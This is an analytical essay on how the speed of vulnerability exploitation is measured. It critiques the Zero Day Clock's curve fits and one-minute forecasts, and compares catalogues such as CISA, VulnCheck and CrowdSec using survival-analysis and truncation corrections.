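The Zero Day Clock's notes and Aviatrix both call the problem with recent years right-censoring, but in statistics that term refers to a milder problem. A case is right-censored if it is in the dataset but its event has not happened yet, like a patient who is still alive when a study ends. If the dataset leaves such cases out entirely, they are right-truncated. A flaw that attackers will first use in 2029 appears in a table of every CVE record, with a publication date and no attack so far, but it does not appear in a table of exploited flaws. The Clock drops every record without a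 confirmed attack, which turns censored cases into truncated ones.

A table of exploited flaws doesn't show whether a cohort was exploited quickly or is still incomplete. If it lists 100 flaws from 2026, all attacked within 90 days, those could be every flaw from that year that attackers will ever use, or the first 45% of about 222, as with the invented attackers. The table would be the same in both cases, even if every date in it were accurate.

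### Corrections

**The same window for every cohort.** The simplest remedy is to count only what happens within a fixed number of days:

1. Choose a window, for example 90 days.
2. Drop every flaw that has been public for less than 90 days.
3. Count the remaining flaws that attackers used within 90 days of publication.
4. Divide by all the remaining flaws, exploited or not.

If the invented attackers eventually use 2% of published flaws, counting only attacks in the first 90 days gives 0.9% for every cohort, and the false trend disappears. The method leaves out attacks after day 90, though, and a longer window excludes more of the recent flaws. A single window also can't separate speed from volume, because the share rises both when attackers get faster and when they use more flaws. Showing the 30-, 90- and 365-day shares together helps, because if attackers are only getting faster, the 30-day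 share rises much more than the 365-day share.

**Kaplan-Meier curves over all flaws.** A fixed window throws away what is known about flaws younger than the window. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patient survival, keeps it. For each day k it takes the number of flaws attacked that day, d(k), and the number still under observation and not yet attacked, n(k). The estimated share of flaws not attacked by day t is the product

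S(t) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × ... × (1 − d(t)/n(t))

Suppose vendors published 1,000 flaws a year ago and another 1,000 sixty days ago. Attackers exploited five flaws from each batch 30 days after publication, and five more from the older batch on day 200. On day 30, 2,000 flaws are under observation and 10 are exploited, so the estimated share not yet exploited is S = 1 − 10/2,000 = 0.995. The younger batch drops out of the calculation after day 60 because it has not been observed for longer. On day 200, 5 of the remaining 995 flaws are exploited, so S = 0.995 × (1 − 5/995) = 0.990. The method therefore estimates that attackers exploit 1% of flaws within 200 days, which is correct if the younger batch follows the same pattern as the older one. Dividing the 15 exploited flaws by 2,000 gives only 0.75%. Averaging the 15 known intervals gives 87 days, whereas the completed record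 would give 115 if the younger batch follows that pattern.

Cyentia, a security data company, works through the same calculation for the time organisations take to fix flaws. In its sample of 1,000 cases, 250 were still open. The 750 closed cases had a mean of 70 days and a median of 20. Treating the open cases as closed on the last day of observation raised the mean to 108 days, which is still too low. Cyentia says the true mean cannot be calculated from such data, because the curve never reaches zero. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, a 2026 study of Linux kernel flaws, also uses the method for time to fix and treats flaws without a fix at the end of the study as censored. RAND applied it to 207 exploits held by a private research group, including those whose flaws were still secret at the end of the study, and estimated that the exploits lasted an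 average of 6.9 years before the public learned of the flaws.

A Kaplan-Meier curve of time to exploitation for all flaws has no median, because attackers exploit fewer than half of them. Analysts can instead report the share exploited within 30, 90 or 365 days of publication, counting earlier attacks as day zero. They also need a separate curve for each cohort to see whether anything has changed, and they can compare two cohorts only up to the age of the younger one.

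Some datasets are truncated, meaning they include only flaws that have been exploited. For such data, Seaman and colleagues describe a version of the Kaplan-Meier estimator that works backwards from the longest delay. For each delay j, it takes the flaws that have been public for at least j days and divides the number attacked after exactly j days by the number attacked after j days or fewer. This ratio estimates the chance that a delay of at most j days is exactly j days.

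Suppose the invented attackers will eventually use 3,000 flaws, of which 1,000 have been public for 2,000 days, 1,000 for a year and 1,000 for 90 days. The dataset contains 2,150 of them so far.

| Delay j (days) | Flaws with exactly this delay | Flaws with this delay or less, if old enough | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 180 | 500 | 1,400 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 450 | 1,350 | 0.33 |

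From the top of the table down, the share attacked within 180 days is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, the share attacked within ten days is 0.70 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.45, and the share attacked before publication (the zero-day share) is 0.45 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.30. These are the true values, whereas a plain count of the 2,150 flaws would have put the zero-day share at 42%.

A researcher fitting a formula can make the equivalent correction by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a delay would have been short enough to observe. Estimates from databases of drug side effects need the same correction, because those databases contain only patients who have already had a reaction. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares the corrected estimate with the uncorrected one.

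These methods give no information about delays longer than the time since the oldest flaw became public, and Seaman and colleagues warn that a formula can fit the observed delays perfectly and still be wrong about the longer ones. The backward calculation also assumes that the delay does not depend on when the flaw was published, an assumption that people who cite the Zero Day Clock dispute. It can show what the data would look like without a trend, but it cannot by itself show that there is no trend. Testing for a trend requires a model in which the delay can vary with the publication date, and there is very little data to fit such a model for the newest cohorts.

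**Correction for reporting delay.** A recent flaw that attackers have used may also be missing because no catalogue has listed it yet. Disease surveillance has dealt with the same delay for decades. Seaman and colleagues cite work from the AIDS epidemic that estimated how long diagnoses took to reach the British surveillance centre. To correct for the delay, the analyst uses older cases to estimate what share of reports arrives within a given number of days, then divides each recent count by that share. If catalogues normally list half of all attacked flaws within ten days of the first attack, and they have listed 12 flaws first attacked ten days ago, the best estimate of the total is 24.

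This correction works only if the older delays are accurate, and in exploitation data they often aren't. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many flaws from a 90-day-old cohort attackers will eventually exploit, and knows of 45 so far. The invented attackers exploit 45% of their flaws within 90 days, so the correct estimate is 100. But if a catalogue's launch has made the old delays look longer, so that only 10% appear to fall within 90 days, the analyst will estimate 450. The estimate will be too high unless the analyst removes the launch effect first.

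### The Clock's redesign

By 8 September 2026, several of these ideas had appeared on the front page of Zero Day Clock. One chart shows how many of every 10,000 published flaws attackers used within 90 days of publication. Using the same 90-day window for every cohort makes old and recent years comparable. In the page's example, the rate is 270 for flaws with a critical severity score and 92 for those rated high. A label marks the 2026 cohort as "44% observable". That matches the share of the year up to about 10 June, since flaws published later had not yet been public for 90 days.

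Other charts show cumulative totals through the year and compare an unfinished year with earlier years only up to the same date. They therefore compare the 674 catalogue listings from the first eight months of 2026 with those from the first eight months of 2025, not all of 2025. The site also shows published records and catalogue listings as separate counts and no longer divides one by the other. It explains that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of records for reasons unrelated to attacks.

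These changes deal with the recent end of the series much better than the early end. The site starts its listing counts in 2021 because earlier coverage is not comparable, but the 90-day chart goes back to flaws published in 2016. Where the date of an attack comes from a catalogue that opened later, an old flaw cannot show an attack within 90 days. The flaw from June 2018, attacked after 10 days and listed after 1,251, would count as not attacked. The catalogue's late launch made such flaws look slow to be attacked under the old method, but with a fixed window it makes them look safe, so the attack rate appears to rise when the catalogues open.

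## Averaging the data and projecting it forward

Even with accurate dates and complete follow-up, a yearly series depends on how its publisher reduces each year's several hundred intervals to one number. A forecast then extends the series into years with no data.

### What each average does

Attackers use some flaws almost at once and others years later, with fewer in between. In Heaton's count of CISA's catalogue, 30% of the entries came within 30 days of publication or earlier, and 47% came more than a year after. The median of 272 days falls in the eleven months between, which contain only 23% of the entries, so it describes few actual flaws.

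The mean and median of time-to-exploit data can be very far apart. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) reports a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 for the time to exploit publication. If 60 of 100 exploits appeared after 2 days and the other 40 after 225 days, the median would be 2 and the mean about 91, but no exploit would have taken close to 91 days.

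Trimming protects a mean against a few absurd values, such as a mistyped year, but the slow cases here are genuine and numerous. In this example, leaving out the five fastest and five slowest exploits lowers the mean only from 91 days to 89.

Outliers don't distort the median, but a small shift in the data can make it jump. Suppose 48 of 100 flaws take 2 days and 52 take 225 days, so the median is 225. If four flaws move from the slow group to the fast one, the median drops to 2 days, a fall of 99%, while the mean only falls from 118 days to 109. Something similar probably happened in the Clock's series between the 2022 and 2023 cohorts. The median fell by 92%, from 68 days to 5.3, and the trimmed mean fell by 52%, but the share of flaws with an interval of zero or less rose only from 34% to 42%.

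A mean near zero is also easy to misread. If attackers exploit half of all flaws 30 days before publication and the other half 30 days after it, the mean is zero, although nobody attacks on the day of publication. Similarly, if the mean were one minute, defenders would not necessarily have a minute to react.

A publisher can avoid the choice by showing the whole distribution. VulnCheck's code plots a running count of exploited flaws from one year before publication to seven years after it. The chart is harder to quote than a single number, which may be why people repeat the single numbers more often.

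### What cleaning does to the averages

An invented cohort of nine flaws has intervals of −400, −60, −10, −0.6, −0.6, 1, 5, 40 and 900 days. The two values of −0.6 are same-day pairs. Applying three cleaning rules one after another gives these results.

| Rule | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | −0.6 | 53 | 56% |
| Set same-day pairs to 0 | 0 | 53 | 56% |
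| Also drop values below −180 | 0.5 | 110 | 50% |
| Also set the other negative values to 0 | 0.5 | 118 | 50% |

Dropping one flaw doubles the mean, because the −400 had been offsetting nearly half of the 900. It also moves the median from zero to half a day. Each rule has a sensible reason, and excluding a few flaws from a cohort of several hundred has a much smaller effect. According to *Certifying Ghosts*, the Clock excluded 66 records for corrupt timestamps and kept 3,549.

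Date errors affect the mean more in small cohorts. On 1 July the Clock's trimmed mean for 2026 was about three hours, based on roughly 73 flaws. About 67 remained after trimming, so correcting one of their dates by 30 days would have moved the mean by about 11 hours.

The last rule in the table comes from Zero Day Clock's first method page, which set negative intervals to zero before taking medians. This doesn't change the median when fewer than half of the flaws have negative intervals, but when more than half do, it makes the median zero however early the attacks came. The later guide drops this rule. If the Clock's calculations also dropped it, the 2026 median of zero means that at most half of the cohort had negative intervals. Since 68% had an interval of zero or less, at least 18% must have been same-day pairs.

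### Refitting the curve

The Clock's first method page fits the formula

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

to the yearly medians by least squares. This method picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the observed medians. For the nine medians in ZeroDayClock's reproducibility guide, the best values are about a = 794 and b = 0.625. The curve starts at 794 days and loses 46% of its height every year.

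| Cohort | Observed median (days) | Curve (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 794 |
| 2019 | 485 | 425 |
| 2020 | 231 | 228 |
| 2021 | 68 | 122 |
| 2022 | 68 | 65 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 35 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 |

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the medians that the curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps) / (sum of squared distances from the average median)

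Here R² is 1 − 8,400/597,500, or 0.986. That meets the minimum of 0.98 required by the audit on the Clock's site and agrees with the 0.98 in *Certifying Ghosts*. Yet the curve is almost seven times too high for 2023 and 37 times too high for 2024.

The fit can have a high R² despite such large errors because least squares measures errors in days. The 2019 gap of 60 days adds 3,600 to the sum of squared gaps, while the 2024 gap of 18 days adds only about 330, even though it is by far the larger relative error. The years 2018 and 2019 also account for nearly three quarters of the denominator of R² because their medians are so far above the 181-day average.

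The recent years have little effect on R². Fitting the formula to only 2018, 2019 and 2020 gives a = 781 and b = 0.55, and that curve still has an R² of 0.98 over all nine cohorts. If the medians from 2023 onwards are replaced with an invented value of 30 days, the original curve has an R² of 0.985 without refitting. So R² can't distinguish a collapse to zero from a plateau at a month.

The late opening of the catalogues most inflated the medians of the three cohorts that determine the curve. Even without that problem, a high R² on nine points would be weak evidence, because an exponential with two adjustable parameters will fit almost any series that starts high and drops steeply. The test of a forecasting curve is how well it predicts years that were not used to fit it.

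### Where the one-minute dates come from

To find the year in which the curve reaches a given time T, in days, one solves the formula for the year:

year = 2018 + ln(a / T) / b

For one day, the formula gives 2018 + 10.7, which falls in 2028. For one minute, T is 1/1,440 and the formula gives 2018 + 22.3, which falls in 2040. *Certifying Ghosts* also gives 2028 as the year the Clock's curve reaches one day, and it mentions a projection of about five days for 2026, which matches the table. The refitted curve is therefore almost certainly the one behind the dashed line on the Clock's chart.

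The published dates are much earlier. Resilient Cyber reported that the Clock's milestones were one day and one hour, both in 2026, and one minute in 2028. According to Strike, a16z's chart reached one minute in 2027. These dates must come from another series or another kind of fit. The milestones that had already passed match the trimmed mean, and Tom's Hardware also described the Clock as projecting the mean. But fitting the same formula to the trimmed means gives even later dates, as the following variations show.

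| Series | Method | One day | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, 2018–2026 | Least squares | 2028 | 2040 |
| Medians, 2019–2026 | Least squares | 2026 | 2035 |
| Medians, 2022–2026 | Least squares | 2023 | 2026 |
| Medians, 2018–2024 | Least squares on logarithms | 2024 | 2030 |
| Trimmed means, 2018–2026 | Least squares | 2037 | 2058 |
| Trimmed means, 2018–2026 | Least squares on logarithms | 2029 | 2040 |
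| Published milestones | Not stated | 2026 | 2028 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms is a common alternative, since it treats a tenfold error the same in 2018 as in 2024. The line follows the later medians better and overshoots the early ones. But the medians for 2025 and 2026 are zero, which has no logarithm, so an analyst has to leave them out or replace them with a small number. If they are replaced, the forecast depends mostly on that arbitrary number. The line reaches one minute at the start of 2029 if the replacement is one hour, late in 2027 if it is ten minutes, and in the second half of 2026 if it is one minute.

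None of the plain exponential fits to the full series comes close to the published dates. Going from one day to one minute is a 1,440-fold drop, which would take between 11 and 12 years at the rate of the fitted median curve. The Clock's milestones for one day and one minute were about two years apart, which would require a 38-fold drop each year. Before 2026, the largest drop in the trimmed mean from one cohort to the next was about 2.5-fold.

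Extending only the latest step does produce dates of this kind. Between the 2025 cohort and the July snapshot of 2026, the trimmed mean fell from 21.5 days to about three hours, a factor of 172. Another such step leads to one minute in 2027, the same date a16z gave. The match may be a coincidence, since a16z described its figure as a projection of the median rather than the trimmed mean, according to Strike. If a16z did extend this step, its one-minute forecast rests on two points, one of which is a part-year cohort of about 73 flaws. The audit on the Clock's site confirmed that the milestones match the model's output, but that does not show whether the model suits the data.

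Jericho doubted the one-minute average for different reasons, the skew in the early years and the inaccurate disclosure dates. Jericho conceded that language models might still shorten the time to exploit, because the most complex exploits used to take weeks to write. That may be right, but the argument rests on what models can do, and a curve fitted to past medians adds no support for it.

### Problems that a better curve would not solve

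An exponential curve approaches zero without reaching it, so no choice of a and b (with a above zero) can produce a negative number. The observed median reached zero with the 2025 cohort, and by August 2026 the trimmed mean in Gerlach's figures was minus 23 hours. *Certifying Ghosts* concedes that time-to-exploit cannot fall below zero and that the curve must therefore flatten. This holds if one sets negative intervals to zero, but the Clock's recent means include them. The paper's safer claim is that the window has already closed for the median exploited flaw, whatever happens to later dates. On the Clock's data, the median had fallen below a day by the 2024 cohort, four years before the date the curve gives.

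*The find-fix asymmetry*, by the pseudonymous author xm4ch1ne, extends Mandiant's series on the time from patch to first exploitation from an estimated −7 days in 2025 to −10 in 2026. The page labels the 2026 value an extrapolation, which most such charts don't do. But it cites the Clock as corroboration, on the grounds that the Clock's median had crossed a "1-week negative mark". The Clock's milestone was a mean falling below one week, and its median was zero.

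Most catalogues record only the day, so no amount of their data could show whether the median had reached one minute. A forecast in minutes needs timestamps to the minute for both ends of the interval, and almost no catalogue has them for the attack.

The published milestones are single years with no range. An analyst can easily estimate part of the uncertainty by drawing flaws at random, with replacement, from each cohort until the new cohort is as large as the old one, then recalculating the nine averages and refitting the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the resulting dates form an interval. This interval accounts only for chance in which flaws are in the sample, not for late CVE records, missing slow attacks or the choice of formula. In the table above, the choices of series, years and method alone move the one-minute date between 2026 and 2058.

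Projections also change when the data do. Resilient Cyber reported that the mean would reach one hour in 2026, while Tom's Hardware gave 2027. An early draft of *Certifying Ghosts* plotted the Clock's projection of five days for 2026 among the observed values. Its author, Mayoral-Vilches, later replaced it with the observed mean of three hours, which fell below zero over the next two months. By then the projections of one day and one hour in 2026 had come true in a sense, but nobody had specified when to measure the mean, and it may rise back above an hour, or above a day, as slow attacks join the 2026 cohort.

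The Clock has since revised its method, so anyone checking the one-minute forecast in 2028 will first have to decide which version of the series it applies to.

### A forecast that somebody can score

The number of CVE records published in a year is much easier to forecast than time-to-exploit, because there are tens of thousands of records, each has a date, and the total is known soon after the year ends. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast in June 2026 that the year's total would be about 66,000. According to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, the count passed that number in mid-September and was 88,770 on 25 October. DefectDojo sells software for managing vulnerability reports and uses the article to announce a product, but its counts come from the public NVD interface.

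With more than two months left in the year, the number of new records was already 34% above FIRST's forecast for the full year. September had 15,074, up from 4,537 a year earlier, and DefectDojo expected more than 17,000 in October. If November and December each bring the same number as October, the total will be around 126,000, nearly twice the forecast.

Whether this was a bad forecast depends on how it compares with others that could have been made in June. The three simple alternatives below use only DefectDojo's counts for 2024 and Aviatrix's counts for 2025 and for the period up to 5 June 2026.

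| Forecast | Records in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same number as in 2025 | 50,000 |
| Same percentage growth as from 2024 to 2025 | 61,400 |
| FIRST | 66,000 |
| The pace up to 5 June, continued to December | 71,700 |
| Actual count by 25 October | 88,770 |

FIRST's forecast did better than two of the three rival methods and worse than the third, which takes one division and one multiplication. All four forecasts missed because none included the jump that began in August. A weakness of this comparison is that it was easy to find a winning rival once the result was known, so forecasters should name their rival model when they make their forecast. One year is also too little to rank the methods.

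A range is more useful than a point to anyone planning staff or budgets, and there are standard ways to score it. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome y, the interval score is

score = (u − l) + 20 · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. The factor 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss that the forecaster accepted. Suppose one forecaster gave 60,000 to 70,000 for a year that ended with 90,000 records, and another gave 45,000 to 95,000. The first scores 10,000 + 20 × 20,000 = 410,000 and the second 50,000. The rule rewards narrow intervals, but it punishes false confidence far more.

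Even a simple count of records depends on when it is made. DefectDojo's figures imply about 59,800 records for the first eight months of 2026, whereas Zero Day Clock had 57,883, from a different source and an earlier date. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that historical monthly counts shift because databases amend and score records after publication. In one of its series of high- and critical-severity flaws, the highest monthly count before Anthropic released its Mythos model in the spring rose from roughly 440 to roughly 490 between two of its analyses.

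A forecast of exploitation speed could meet the same conditions. For example, a forecaster could predict the share of CVE records published between January and June 2027 that CISA or VulnCheck will list as exploited within 90 days of publication, counted on 31 December 2027. The forecaster would give a 90% interval and keep copies of both catalogues, in case CISA or VulnCheck changes its rules or later imports a batch of old entries. The rival forecast could be that the share will match that for records published in the first half of 2026, counted on 31 December 2026.

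## Whether exploitation has become faster

Published estimates of time-to-exploit for 2025 include −7, 0, 5, 12, 30, 44 and 120 days. They are based on much of the same public record but use different start dates, end dates and sets of flaws, and some are means while others are medians.

The lowest figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. The zero is the Zero Day Clock's median, and the 30 is Aviatrix's median for all the flaws CISA listed that year. Rapid7 (2026) gave five days in its annual threat report, and Arve Kjoelen, chief information security officer at the security company Barracuda, gave 12 in *The KEV gap*. Both measured how long after a flaw's publication CISA listed it. The other two figures are Flashpoint's average and VulnCheck's median.

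Two newer estimates appeared in October 2026. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) summarises Rapid7's report on the third quarter. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attack reports from servers running the company's free security software.

| Producer | Start | End | Flaws covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, series collected by xm4ch1ne | Patch | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) |
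| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws in its own database | Mean of 745 days (2020), 518, 405, 296, 115, 44 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of exploitation | Flaws first seen exploited in the period | Median of 192 days (2024), 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, annual report | Publication | CISA listing | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median down from 8.5 days to 5.0 (2025) |
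| Rapid7, third quarter, in Pogorelec | Disclosure | Exploitation | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Mean of 3 days; 71% within a week |
| EUVD data, in *Certifying Ghosts* | CVE record | Catalogue listing | 1,632 flaws, nearly all from CISA's list | Median of 202 days (2021), 24 (2022), 5 (2023) |
| CIRCL, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 2,389 flaws exploited after disclosure, all years | Median of 298 days |
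| Heaton | CVE record | CISA listing | All 1,656 entries to August 2026 | Median of 272 days |
| Kjoelen | CVE record | CISA listing | 608 flaws published since 2022 and listed since 2023 | Median of 9 days |
| CrowdSec | Publication | First attack on its network | 332 flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |

### Nine months or nine days

Heaton's figure of 272 days and Kjoelen's figure of nine days come from the same subtraction on the same catalogue. Heaton used every entry, including those added in bulk in 2021 and 2022. Kjoelen started with the 740 entries CISA had added since the start of 2023 and excluded the 132 flaws published before 2022. The excluded flaws were typically five and a half years old when CISA listed them. One of them, exploited by the Conficker worm, was published in 2008 and listed in May 2026.

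Heaton's median is the typical age of a flaw when CISA added it to its list. Kjoelen's is the typical time CISA takes to flag a recent flaw, counting only flaws it flags within the first few years. Neither measures how long attackers took to exploit a flaw.

CISA listed 48% of the recent flaws within a week of publication, and Kjoelen concludes that attackers were almost certainly using them before they were public. But that 48% would also include a flaw first attacked on day two and listed on day six. Attackers can easily be that quick. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which exploitation began 35 minutes after proof-of-concept code came out.

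Right truncation makes the nine-day figure too short. The oldest of the 608 flaws came out in 2022, so they cannot include one that CISA will take five and a half years to list. Excluding the 132 older flaws removes the slow cases from earlier years, and the newer flaws that CISA will be slow to list are not yet in the data.

Putting the 132 back gives a rough correction. Demographers calculate life expectancy from the deaths of a single year by assuming that today's young will eventually die at the rates of today's old. Similarly, the ages of all the flaws CISA lists in one year can stand in for the ages at which it would eventually list the flaws of one cohort. Aviatrix's yearly medians for all listings since 2023 run from 15 to 44 days, so the median for the whole period lies between them. Truncation thus makes Kjoelen's figure two to five times too small. The corrected figure is probably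 still a little low, because the number of published flaws is growing and so each year's listings contain too many young ones.

The trend in CISA's data also depends on how the flaws are grouped. Kjoelen's median for recent flaws rose from 6 days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 in 2026. This series is biased upward over time, because the oldest flaw that could count was less than two years old in 2023 but more than four by 2026, which left more room each year for slow cases. Between 2024 and 2025, Rapid7's median from the same catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, while Kjoelen's rose from 9 to 12. Rapid7 probably used a narrower set, since it counted 146 exploited flaws for 2025 and CISA listed 245.

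In the EUVD data, which copies CISA's, the median is 202 days for the 2021 cohort, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. *Certifying Ghosts* bases no claims on cohorts from before CISA's catalogue opened, which rules out most of 2021. That leaves the drop from 24 days to 5, followed by single-digit medians. This matches the Clock's trend, but the match is weaker evidence than Mayoral-Vilches takes it to be, because both series group flaws by year and leave out attacks that have not happened yet.

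### Two averages that fall every year

Flashpoint's average time-to-exploit has fallen every year since 2020. Flashpoint almost certainly groups flaws by the year they were disclosed. If it grouped them by the year attackers first used them, the 2025 average would include many old flaws. VulnCheck's 2025 data contain 111 flaws that were more than four years old, and these alone would add at least 183 days to the average.

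If so, the 2020 flaws had been public for an average of five and a half years by the end of 2025, and the 2025 flaws for six months. The table compares Flashpoint's average with this follow-up time, which assumes that disclosures were spread evenly over each year and that the count closed on 31 December 2025.

| Year of disclosure | Average time-to-exploit (days) | Average follow-up (days) | Ratio |
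|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 745 | 2,009 | 37% |
| 2021 | 518 | 1,644 | 32% |
| 2022 | 405 | 1,279 | 32% |
| 2023 | 296 | 914 | 32% |
| 2024 | 115 | 548 | 21% |
| 2025 | 44 | 183 | 24% |

Between the 2021 and 2023 cohorts, the average time-to-exploit fell by 43% and the follow-up period by 44%, so shorter follow-up can explain the drop without any change in attackers' speed. The 2024 and 2025 averages are about 35% and 26% lower than follow-up alone would suggest. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of the average to follow-up could change even if attackers' speed did not, but it leaves a fall of perhaps a third, compared with 94% in the headline figure.

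Mandiant's series is better evidence. It measures from the patch date, so a late CVE record does not affect it. Mandiant also seems to have calculated each figure soon after the period ended (it published the 2023 figure in 2024), which makes follow-up time more similar across cohorts than in a series calculated for all years at once. Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days to 32 within about three years, and then to five.

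To use the five-day average in deciding how fast to patch, a company would need to know whether it includes zero-days. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner's analysis covered 138 flaws disclosed in 2023, 97 of which attackers had used as zero-days. If the average includes all 138 and counts the zero-days as zero days or less, the other 41 flaws took at least about 17 days on average to be exploited. If it excludes the zero-days, those 41 took five.

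The mean times from patch to exploitation for 2024 and 2025 are negative, so they must include zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. A mean that includes zero-days can fall even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days ten days before the patch and other flaws 17 days after it. The mean is 3.5 days if half the flaws are zero-days, about −2 days if 70% are, and about −7 days if 90% are. The share of zero-days may grow because the threat has worsened or because defenders have become better at detecting them. The mean also falls if vendors take longer to patch flaws that are already under attack.

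An average time-to-exploit that mixes zero-days with flaws attacked after the patch doesn't show how long customers had to install the patch. They had no time if attackers used the flaw a week before the patch came out, and more than two weeks if the attack came 17 days after it. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* nonetheless uses the average of −7 days to argue that defenders have a "minutes" problem.

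Charrier and Weiner called their figures conservative because companies rarely publish the date of first exploitation, and some give only the month or quarter. An error of a few weeks in individual dates matters little for an average of 63 days but could matter a lot for a drop from −1 day to −7 days.

### The same number of days for every cohort

VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 contains the closest thing to a fair comparison. Patrick Garrity grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVE records were published and counted those that entered the catalogue within 31 days. He found 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in 2026. (The first two numbers must also be for half-years, because VulnCheck recorded 336 such flaws in all of 2025.) The 2026 number will rise slightly, because some flaws published in June had not yet had the full 31 days to enter the catalogue.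 With counts of this size, chance could hide a real change of about 20% in either direction.

Over the same period, the number of published flaws grew quickly, rising 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year. The chance that attackers would use a newly published flaw within a month therefore fell.

The same report nevertheless describes exploitation as faster, because the median time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck's breakdown shows where the drop came from.

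| Time from CVE record to first evidence | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share exploited within a month of publication was 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Within that group, attacks came later in 2026, with fewer on or before publication day and more in the weeks after. The median time to exploit fell because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the total. VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the first evidence of exploitation, so a surge of new CVE records lowers the median simply by giving attackers more young flaws to choose from.

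VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day shows no clear trend either. It was 27% in 2023, 23.6% in 2024, 28.96% in 2025 and 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Although the share rose in 2025, Garrity described the timing of exploitation that year as "highly consistent" with 2024. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024* gave a median of 192 days for 2024, and the 2025 median was 120 days.

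VulnCheck's own work affects this share because the company assigns identifiers to some flaws that attackers are already using, and those records come out after the first evidence of exploitation. It published 81 of the 884 records for 2025 and 34 of the 495 for early 2026. If all of them counted as exploited on or before publication, excluding them would lower the shares to about 22% and 18%.

The redesigned Zero Day Clock has a chart that compares the first half of each year. If a catalogue lists a flaw on or before the day of its CVE record, the flaw enters the data as soon as the record does, so incomplete follow-up cannot distort the most recent year's column.

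| First half of | CVE records published | Flaws newly listed as exploited | Listed on or before the day of the CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,400 | 220 | 77 |
| 2022 | 12,000 | 316 | 74 |
| 2023 | 14,000 | 247 | 125 |
| 2024 | 20,000 | 449 | 178 |
| 2025 | 24,000 | 436 | 169 |
| 2026 | 36,000 | 485 | 134 |

The early listings more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 and have since fallen by a quarter. They grew while more people were watching for exploitation. *2024 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*, by Garrity, reports that VulnCheck opened its catalogue to the public at the start of 2024, added Shadowserver's data over three months from November 2023, and arranged CVE numbers for exploited flaws known to the WordPress security company Wordfence. Garrity lists the Shadowserver data and the Wordfence CVEs as possible sources of bias, and both would raise the number of early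 listings in 2024.

Later changes of this kind should also have raised the 2026 numbers. CrowdSec, which VulnCheck added as a source in 2025, was the first to report 64 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck was the first to report another 37. About a fifth of the entries came from sources that had only recently begun to contribute on this scale. Some of those flaws were old, and other sources would have reported some of them anyway. But if the recorded number of quickly exploited flaws stays level while more people look for them, the true number may have fallen.

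The Clock's 90-day chart breaks the rates down by severity. Its latest rates, for flaws published in the first months of 2026, are 398 attacked per 10,000 published for critical flaws, 74 for high, 23 for medium and 8 for low. If these are comparable with the site's reading guide, which gives 270 for critical and 92 for high, the rate has risen by almost half for critical flaws and fallen by a fifth for high ones. That could mean attackers are concentrating on the most useful flaws, or that there has been a change in which flaws get a critical score. The 2026 rates cover less than half a year of publications, so later months could change them.

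### What sensors can add

CrowdSec's data come from production servers rather than a catalogue. When a new flaw becomes important enough, the company sends a detection rule to hundreds of thousands of machines and records who tries to exploit it. Attackers went after 36% of the 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication, 27% after two to seven days and 22% after eight to 30 days.

CrowdSec's figure is 85% within a month, against VulnCheck's 38%. The two are compatible because VulnCheck's figure includes old flaws that attackers had only just started exploiting, while CrowdSec's probably leans towards new flaws, for which it was writing rules, and towards mass attacks, which reach hundreds of thousands of servers quickly. CrowdSec's published breakdown shows that exploitation is often fast, but it pools seven quarters, so it does not establish the company's conclusion that the time defenders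 have to respond is shrinking to hours.

CrowdStrike's widely quoted figure has the same limitation. Lagonsin reports that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours. That figure can only cover flaws that CrowdStrike saw under attack. It measures the delay from the code's release, which may come months after disclosure, and it has no figure from an earlier year for comparison.

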